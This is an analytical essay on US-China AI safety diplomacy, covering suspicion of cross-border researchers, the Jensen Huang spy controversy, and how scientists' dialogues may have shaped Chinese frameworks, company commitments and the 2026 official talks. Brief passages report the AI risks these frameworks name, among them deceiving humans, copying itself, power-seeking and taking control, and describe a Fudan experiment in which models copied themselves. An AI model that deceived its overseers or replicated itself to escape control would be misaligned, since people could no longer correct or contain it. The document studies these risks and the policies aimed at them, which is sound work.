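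Another argument is that a lead gives Washington leverage in safety talks. A country that is behind and short of chips has more reason to accept limits on both sides, since they would also hold back its stronger rival. McGuire wants the largest possible lead, and hopes for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and only "modest constraints" on American abilities. His position seems to depend on something like this argument, since China would have little reason to accept such uneven terms from an equal.

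But the United States needs something to offer China, as well as a lead, to have leverage. McGuire, like Sheehan, wants to keep chips out of the safety talks, so the Americans could not promise to relax the controls in return for a Chinese commitment. Beijing would have to accept limits while it was behind the United States and expected to stay behind.

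## Suspicion of the people who cross

A researcher who obeys every export rule can still come under suspicion because of the friendships that make her useful as a go-between. She needs people in the other country who will talk frankly and may know someone powerful, and an intelligence officer looks for the same qualities in a recruit. From outside, governments can't easily tell the two kinds of relationship apart, so both Washington and Beijing have at times treated contact itself as a warning sign.

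### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. It soon reached universities, where prosecutors mostly accused scientists of hiding Chinese posts or Chinese grants from American funders.

The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) compiled their own list for MIT Technology Review in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant undisclosed ties. About three quarters of the defendants had not been convicted, partly because many were in China, out of prosecutors' reach.

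Anming Hu, a Chinese-Canadian physicist, lost his job at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, after prosecutors accused him of concealing his ties to a university in Beijing. FBI agents had followed him for nearly two years without finding evidence that he was a spy, according to *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026). His first trial ended with a hung jury in June 2021. A judge acquitted him that September, and the university later took him back. Knoxville's newspaper reported from the trial that an FBI agent had also pressed Hu to spy for the United States.

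Some prosecutions succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying about his links to a Chinese university and recruitment programme. He took a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said the initiative had helped create a "harmful perception" that prosecutors treat people with ties to China differently, but that he had seen no bias in their decisions. None of the best-known cases concerned AI safety. But the academic cases centered on foreign appointments, shared grants and visits, and a scientist usually needs some of these to work with colleagues in China.

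### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

In *Caught in the crossfire*, a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on morale. Between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities.

| Response | Share |
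|---|---|
| Would like to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |

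Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the figures could overstate fear among all such scientists. The survey also covered every field, and scientists who worry about a collaboration do not necessarily end it. Even so, a professor who avoids federal grants for fear of an error on a disclosure form will probably hesitate to join a dialogue with officials in Beijing.

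Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' moves through the affiliations on their papers. According to a summary by Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy, departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and about two thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China account for some of the increase. Scientists who return because they feel unsafe may be less willing to call their old colleagues than those who left on good terms.

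### American visas and research money

Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has kept out Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields or with connections to the Communist Party. Within weeks President Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire from abroad.

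Congress has been just as hard to predict. In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed a proposal to deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions. Negotiators left it out of the final defence act that December, but seven months later the National Science Foundation introduced its own ban.

These reversals probably deter people almost as much as the rules do. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford who works on detecting deception in AI models might be invited to speak at a safety forum in Shanghai. She would know current American methods better than a professor who left Princeton twenty years ago. But if her visa needed renewing, she would have to weigh a short talk against the risk of not getting back in to finish her degree.

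### Chinese limits on travel

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers would reveal China's progress in AI. They also feared that Washington might have an executive detained and use the case as a bargaining chip, as many in China believe it did with Meng Wanzhou of Huawei, whom Canada arrested at American request in 2018. The advice was not a ban, but those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

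Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people these limits affect.

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had stopped two founders of Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Chinese bodies also withdrew funding for travel to NeurIPS that spring. But Chinese scholars still took part in the London scientists' dialogue and Senator Sanders's panel in April. The limits seem to affect people with commercial secrets more than they affect senior professors. That makes sense as security policy, but it keeps the people who decide how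 Chinese companies test their models away from such meetings.

The debriefings after a trip may make an executive guarded, since anything an American tells him could end up in a report. They also give him a chance to tell officials about a safety practice that impressed him.

### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

The most prominent recent case of suspicion involves Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who took no known part in safety dialogues and had long argued that Washington should let his company sell chips to China. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that he had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman not related to him. It also reported that she had been in contact with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and had given it information, according to Asian News International's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence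 Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026). She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials had investigated over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips.

Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on 12 November, as PBS News reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Eleven days later Nvidia's board reinstated him at Trump's behest, according to the Associated Press in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026).

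It remains unestablished whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters report, describes agencies that agree on the underlying facts but draw different conclusions:

- A classified memo by Rubio indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset, according to the New York Times.
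- The FBI, which leads counterintelligence investigations, assessed that the intelligence does not show her to be an officer or an asset of the Chinese services.
- The CIA found no clear sign that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but left open the possibility of new evidence.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and China has denied the allegations. Jensen Huang told House committee chairs on 1 December that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had ever given her confidential information. He also said the government had never warned him about her, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026).

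Members of both parties reacted with anger, much of it about chips and the administration's closeness to Nvidia. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked whether anyone had told officials not to investigate because of Huang's relationship with Trump, as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Democrats React to Nvidia Shock as They Prepare for Power*. Three Republican committee chairmen said Huang's reinstatement did not settle the questions about smuggling. The House questioned him for more than 11 hours. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the law, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A Chinese expert told the state newspaper Global Times that the questioning had become a "political loyalty test".

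The scandal did not stop the two governments from talking. One analyst had warned of a diplomatic freeze like the one after the Chinese balloon in 2023, according to The Star's *Will Nvidia former CEO Jensen Huang’s affair become another ‘spy balloon’ saga* (2026). But Trump and Xi met a week after the resignation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the allegations had not come up, AsiaOne reported.

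On 5 December an interviewer asked the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, about Alice Huang's alleged links to the ministry. He answered that "any Chinese national" is subject to laws that require sharing information with the intelligence services, a claim that would apply to Chinese scientists and scholars too. He referred to military-civil fusion, but American officials usually cite Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work.

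In *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, the columnist Jim Geraghty (2026) took Ratcliffe's appearance as a blow to those who doubt that Huang was a spy. He also argued that Ratcliffe would have had little reason to discuss her with the congressional leaders who oversee intelligence if she had never endangered national security. That second argument is at least about Huang, whereas the law applies equally to Andrew Yao, a student in Berkeley and more than a billion other people, so it cannot show which of them is a spy. The law is a reason to be careful about what one tells any Chinese citizen, but an official who treats it as evidence of spying will suspect every Chinese participant in every dialogue.

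The suspicion has also spread to Americans. April Moh, a board member of a civil rights group, said women in technology had told her that colleagues questioned them about laptop security when they visited China. *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (Tang, 2026) reports that another woman had faced jokes about being a spy. KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* describes similar fears. These are anecdotes from the first weeks of a scandal, but they concern the kind of trip that safety researchers also make.

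### The case against unofficial dialogue

Critics of Track II can argue, without believing that every Chinese scholar is a spy, that an "unofficial" meeting is unofficial only for the Americans. An American professor can criticise the president there and keep their job, while a Chinese professor at a state university may need permission to travel and could lose a good deal by departing from the official position. The Americans may therefore mistake a government message for a colleague's own opinion.

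Some of the institutions involved have direct links to intelligence agencies. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, is widely understood to belong to the Ministry of State Security. From 2009 it held a long series of meetings on cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The American participants knew about the ministry connection, but a computer scientist attending a dialogue on AI for the first time might not.

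Chinese intelligence has also used academic exchange as cover. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, then asked him for technical information. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021. In a separate case involving AI, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

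Influence is harder to detect than theft. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told Huang at the Senate hearing that spies also influence their targets, according to a transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026). In safety talks, the worry is that Chinese participants will encourage Americans to campaign for limits that Washington would enforce and Beijing would ignore. Americans who campaigned sincerely could still serve that purpose.

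The current dispute over copying models makes this worry easier to believe. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If the agencies are right, a safety promise from one of these companies is harder to trust, because the Chinese government may have tolerated its breach of another company's terms.

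Americans raised much the same objection to the Pugwash Conferences. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security published an analysis that treated the conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. The staff had reason to think Moscow hoped to use the meetings that way, but the meetings also helped turn Soviet scientists against missile defence.

### Why participants with official ties are still worth meeting

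Defenders of dialogue can concede that Chinese participants answer to the state, because an argument about AI risk can affect Chinese policy only if it reaches someone in the government or the party. A scholar with no official connections would pose less of a security risk but could do very little to influence policy. An expert from a state institute that helps write AI standards is worth inviting to a scientists' meeting because of her official connections, even though they worry American security officers.

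Like signatures on joint statements, a Chinese participant's remarks in a meeting are most informative when acting on them would burden China. If he only praises cooperation and complains about chip controls, the Americans learn only the official position, which is already public. Organisers can therefore guard against influence by asking what each side would have to give up and by treating one-sided proposals as bargaining.

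Washington also learns from contact. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché who defended official AI talks in 2026, asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument is effective with American sceptics, but it describes exactly what a Chinese security official fears, which helps to explain why Beijing wants to debrief its travellers. An American who defends a dialogue at home as a source of intelligence makes it harder for the Chinese participants to defend it in Beijing.

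Chu's argument also applies only partly to unofficial talks. Diplomats know what their government wants to learn, and reporting back is part of their job. A professor may notice less and tell fewer people, but may hear franker opinions.

Cooperation does not always require trust. The US government proposed in September 2026 that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that such a system would rest on "shared vulnerabilities" and would not need strategic trust first. Private experts can likewise compare how their countries classify accidents even if each expects the other to report everything, because neither loses anything when the conversation is reported.

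The critics are right that sharing technical detail is risky, and their case is strongest when a company's engineers meet people from a rival government. It is weaker when the discussion is about published tests or red lines, because a spy would learn little that isn't already public. Chinese participants could still influence the Americans in those discussions, but the Americans can check any claim they hear against what Chinese companies and regulators do.

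### Who still attends, and where

Suspicion is less of a risk for people who are already secure. A famous professor with tenure can survive an awkward question from a security officer, and a retired official knows the rules. A young engineer at an American laboratory has more to lose, especially if she was born in China, and so does a Chinese founder whose company might need the government's approval for a sale. Chinese executives still appear at meetings arranged by the Chinese side, such as CPIFA's dialogue with Craig Mundie's group. Dialogues therefore tend to bring together people who have met before and whom their governments trust, while engineers with recent experience of testing models stay away.

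Suspicion has a more visible effect on where the dialogues meet. The scientists' dialogues have never met in the United States, and the organisers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue prefer neutral countries. Some of these choices had practical reasons, such as a willing host. Meeting in Singapore or Venice also spares Chinese participants an American visa interview, and neither side has to travel to the other's capital. But it reduces the dialogues' influence, since a senator or a laboratory's head of testing can drop in on a meeting in Washington or San Francisco far more easily than on one in Venice.

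Participants also choose their words for readers at home. They can speak frankly in private because nobody will quote them, and then publish a text that avoids whatever would embarrass either government. If the text doesn't mention military AI or chip controls, an outsider cannot tell whether the participants agreed, argued or never raised the subject.

Participants can keep a meeting from the public without keeping it from their own governments. The organisers of the secret Geneva talks in 2023 briefed both governments first. Ratcliffe complained that Huang had failed to report a relationship while holding a security clearance. Americans with clearances must already report unofficial foreign travel and close, continuing contacts with foreigners, and many former officials in Track II still hold clearances. Briefing both governments protects the participants, but it also gives each government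 a chance to discourage the meeting.

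## What reached Chinese rules, AI companies and the two governments

Governments and companies seldom record where they got an idea, so a claim that a safety norm spread through one of these channels has to rest on indirect evidence. The new rule or practice should come after the contact and share something distinctive with what people discussed there, and a participant should have been able to influence it. A change can meet all three conditions and still have another cause. In China that cause is often domestic, because the Communist Party has its own reasons for wanting tight control over software that writes text for hundreds of millions of people.

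### Loss of control in Chinese policy documents

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for years ahead. Its decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Economist took this as a sign that Xi Jinping was listening to scientists' warnings. The timing is consistent with that reading, since Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their foreign colleagues had presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing four months earlier. Xi also sent Yao a public letter that June, but it praised him for training scientists and did not mention AI risk.

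The sentence is too short to trace to a source. It appears in a paragraph on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and it uses the word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. An official could therefore comply by policing what chatbots write about politics.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 with the national computer emergency response centre, under guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Asia Society calls the second version, published on 15 September 2025, the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. Neither version is legally binding.

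The 2024 version lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, as a future possibility in which AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The 2025 version makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle and adds that the danger might follow a sudden, unexpected jump in ability. It also recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical points and that operators have emergency stops for extreme cases, and it introduces a scale for grading a system's risk.

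Copying and power-seeking are also among the red lines, which the scientists had published six months before the first version. But TC260 had raised most of the dangers on the scientists' Beijing list before they did. On 29 February 2024, less than two weeks before their Beijing meeting, it issued basic safety requirements for generative AI services. In them, it told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malicious software or making biological or chemical weapons. The scientists' earlier Oxford statement had named no red lines, so the committee must have found these ideas somewhere else.

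American publications are a likely source. In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on its GPT-4 model that discussed power-seeking and described tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Anyone in Beijing could download the report. Gathering resources appears in that report and in the 2024 framework, but not among the red lines.

The demand for human control is older still and has Chinese origins. National ethical norms from September 2021 required that AI always remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that issued them, and only later joined the scientists' dialogues. Xi repeated the demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the scientists published their first statement. The framework's introduction names that initiative as the policy it carries out. By the time Xi spoke in Washington in September 2026 of keeping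 AI "under human control", the phrase had been in Chinese documents for five years. Roytburg noticed that he was also echoing speeches made at the UN Security Council a day earlier.

The stronger language of 2025 came two months after the scientists' Shanghai statement on deceptive systems, a short time for several agencies to revise a national document. A domestic explanation is at least as plausible. That April, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should build systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the session, had not signed any of the scientists' statements.

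Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that China and other governments drew on the scientists' work comes from *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' own announcement of the Venice statement. Officials may well have consulted the texts. According to Asia Society, China's Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua institute where Xue is founding dean and Fu Ying is honorary dean. But the ministry cannot direct the agencies that regulate AI. The framework came from the CAC's side of the government, which has its own channel to the leadership. Nobody has shown that a participant in the dialogues helped to draft it. The statements probably gave officials more support for worries they already had.

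China's binding rules show even less sign of the dialogues. Sheehan describes how the early ones dealt with the way AI creates and spreads information online. More recent ones cover labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and agents. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Developers must register and test their models, and the tests have mostly looked for forbidden or harmful content. Still, experts from companies and universities help write China's technical standards, so a scientist who attended a dialogue could bring its ideas into later standards.

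### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists' dialogues are more closely connected to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Asia Society names Yao and Xue among its senior backers. Its members include the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao founded, and BAAI, which helped host the meeting that produced the red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT are also members.

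The dates also fit, since the scientists in Venice had asked each country five months earlier to set up an authority that could detect and respond to AI accidents. But the association does not match what they asked for. It has no power over companies and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network and has "development" before "safety".

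Other governments offered a more obvious model for China's institute. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several countries followed, and a year later these institutes formed an international network without China, which then had no equivalent body to send to their meetings. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms predicts that China would create one, since states often copy an institution to gain standing among those that already have it. The dialogues had brought together many of the people who built China's version, but China would have had a reason to build it even without the dialogues.

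CnAISDA is an association, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government body, and this difference could make the official talks awkward. CAISI, formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CnAISDA has good relations with Chinese developers, but its testers do not seem to work with them as closely as CAISI does with American ones. Asia Society thinks the talks might push China to concentrate model testing in a few of the association's members and give those members more authority.

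### What Chinese companies promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, joined later. The companies promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, a framework explaining how they would do this.

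Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months before Seoul, so they could have influenced Zhipu's decision to join the Seoul commitments. Both texts describe a point beyond which a developer must not go. But the British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies of this kind in 2023. Zhang may therefore have learned the idea elsewhere, although his signature in Beijing shows that he was open to it. Zhipu had published no framework when the deadline passed.

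In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted that the commitments closely resembled those of Western companies. They came seven months after the Seoul commitments, and one company signed both, so the dates, wording and people are all consistent with influence from Seoul. However, the Chinese companies promised testing, which demands little of them, but did not promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous, which could mean giving up a product.

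### What Chinese laboratories test

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, goes furthest in putting the scientists' proposals into practice. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model has crossed an early-warning line, so the developer needs stronger safeguards and should limit who can use it.
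- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, release or both.

The Venice statement had described much the same arrangement of red lines and early warnings ten months earlier. People from both organisations signed the scientists' statements, so this is the best evidence that the dialogues influenced Chinese technical work. But Google DeepMind had published a framework with early-warning tests in May 2024, before Venice, and the Chinese engineers could have worked from that.

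Researchers applied the Shanghai framework to 18 models and found none in a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but Mythos made that result obsolete within a year. The framework does not bind any company, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory trains models itself, so it can apply the framework to its own work.

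The same ideas also spread through published work, without any meeting. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that one of Meta's models had copied itself in 50 percent of trials and one of Alibaba's in 90 percent, after the researchers gave the models the necessary tools and told them to copy themselves. The team said it had followed the methods OpenAI and Google used to test their own models, but it reached a more worrying conclusion than the American companies had and described the result as crossing a "red line".

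Outside ratings give a rough idea of how much of this has changed company practice. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, three Chinese (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu; DeepSeek; and Alibaba) and two American (xAI and Meta), received some form of D. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both failed that July. On these grades, the gap between the best American companies and the rest is wider than the gap between the two countries.

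The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and Stuart Russell, a founder of the scientists' dialogues, was one of the reviewers. Companies also lose marks for information they don't disclose, which counts against Chinese developers because they answer to regulators and are less used to publishing safety policies. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities. If so, DeepSeek had adopted part of the norm without disclosing it, and neither a rating nor a foreign scientist could have detected this.

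### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest change in what a Chinese company does came from Moonshot AI. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported the effect on a hacking test in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026):

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
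| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

Moonshot gave up some ability that customers might have paid for, which none of the company promises had required. But the removal took back only 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model had gained, about a sixth. The model still passes 81 percent of a hacking test, so it remains highly capable of hacking. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the weights became public on 4 November, so anyone could download the model and try to train the missing skills back in.

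The timing is consistent with influence from the scientists' London statement, which six months earlier had recommended removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. But the scientists meant biological knowledge. For cyberattacks, they wanted testing before release, a delay and early access for defenders. Moonshot and its founder, Yang Zhilin, also have no known role in the dialogues.

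OpenAI had already filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of the open-weight models it released in August 2025, so Moonshot had a public precedent. Moonshot also had a strong commercial motive to show that it took misuse seriously, because it faced distillation accusations and the threat of American sanctions. Pressure from a rival government may therefore have influenced the company more than persuasion by colleagues did, although both could have contributed.

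### The official talks of 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted official talks on AI after a two-year gap. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

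The two sides first discussed AI in September, during trade consultations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the officials publicly associated with the talks, are responsible for trade and finance. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

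After Xi's state visit later that week, both governments published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two governments' texts on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, but the White House calls the subject "SI", for "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it "AI". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what one government would have to tell the other.

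Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table separates what both governments put in writing from what only one reported.

| 2026 | In both governments' written statements | Reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Nothing on AI that both published | China: agreement to start a dialogue. Bessent: its aim is to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| September, before the leaders' talks | Nothing | China: a first AI dialogue within the trade talks. Bessent: an American proposal on reporting incidents. Trump: China, like the United States, wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" |
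| 26 September, after the state visit | The dialogue, another exchange in November, and a channel for incidents | White House: agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| November, Shenzhen | Nothing on military AI | Xi: AI should always remain under human control. Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI |

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on television the day after the meeting. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", he said, as AsiaOne reported. Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), an official Chinese account in Russian, includes only Xi's general call to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The 2024 nuclear agreement covered far less, but both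 governments published it. Beijing has not confirmed the Shenzhen agreement, so it rests on an American official's account of a conversation.

Bessent's word is also the only evidence that the two governments may discuss testing. On 10 November he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs one of the Track II dialogues, that he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech. Testing is not on the September lists. If such exchanges happen, they will be the first official US-China talks about pre-release testing, the norm that the scientists have promoted most consistently.

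Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though the article also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make working-level contacts more lasting. The presidents were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

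### Did the governments follow the scientists?

The scientists' London statement came out of a meeting in April 2026, a month before the Beijing summit, and dealt mainly with attacks by people not acting for a government. Bessent later said the new talks were aimed at the same problem. The two September texts are much vaguer than the London statement. They set no threshold for dangerous abilities, require no delay before release and contain no binding compact.

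Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared before the scientists finished their text, explains most of the resemblance. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, also cited Mythos in an essay on the eve of the Beijing summit. The scientists, the think tank and finance ministers all took up the same danger within a few weeks of the model's appearance, so each could have done so without being persuaded by the others.

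But Chinese experts had been asking for talks before Mythos existed, so the model does not explain everything. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for a return to official dialogue on AI. Fu Ying, who has taken part in both the scientists' and the Brookings dialogues, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Mythos may have led governments to accept what people in the unofficial channels were already recommending.

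The incident channel is closer to proposals from the policy dialogues than to the scientists' London text. On 12 May, four months before the American government did so, Xiao Qian, who helps run the Chinese side of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and early warning on 14 May. Kyle Chan's proposal for emergency lines had come out of the same dialogue as Xiao's. Officials on both sides had therefore heard the idea from people they knew.

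Still, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and any diplomat would think of one for AI. Roytburg compares the American proposal with what Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked of the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei's speech cannot have inspired the proposal, because Bessent was already working on the channel at the preparatory meetings the weekend before. Anthropic may, however, have made the case privately. Nobody in either government has publicly credited a particular source.

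The Shenzhen agreement has a similar history. The experts in the Brookings dialogue had agreed by 2024 that AI-enabled weapons need human oversight. But Pentagon policy had required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, and Chinese leaders had their own formula about human control, so each side could accept the principle without changing what it was doing. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety. Amodei has used that expression for years, but it is also a common English idiom, so Xie may not have taken it from him.

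### Chinese influence on Washington and American companies

There is hardly any evidence that ideas also travelled in the other direction. The best candidate is an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can run classified tests of what the models can do in a cyberattack. This resembles the testing and delay that the London scientists had recommended two months earlier.

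Asia Society traces the order to the Office of the National Cyber Director, with help from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, none of which has a known connection with the scientists' dialogues. The order sets up a voluntary process with a secret threshold, whereas the scientists wanted developers and governments to agree on a threshold and make it binding. Anthropic had also limited access to Mythos before the London meeting so that selected defenders could repair flaws first, which gave the officials an American example to follow.

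American officials have had few chances to pick up Chinese ideas. According to Asia Society, those responsible for AI, including CAISI's staff, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. The administration was also unlikely to take advice from Chinese scientists because it can be suspicious even of American experts. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic.

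That June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented the order. Many American testing methods have reached China through published documents, as the Fudan experiment shows, so the pause may slow the spread of safety norms more than a cancelled meeting would.

Sheehan argues that Americans are failing to learn from Chinese regulators, who have four years of experience in registering and testing models. In his view, China's rules have not slowed its companies much. He would not copy the censorship, but he notes that Chinese policy experts readily adapt good American ideas. He thinks Americans should be equally willing to adapt Chinese ones, which suggests that they are not yet.

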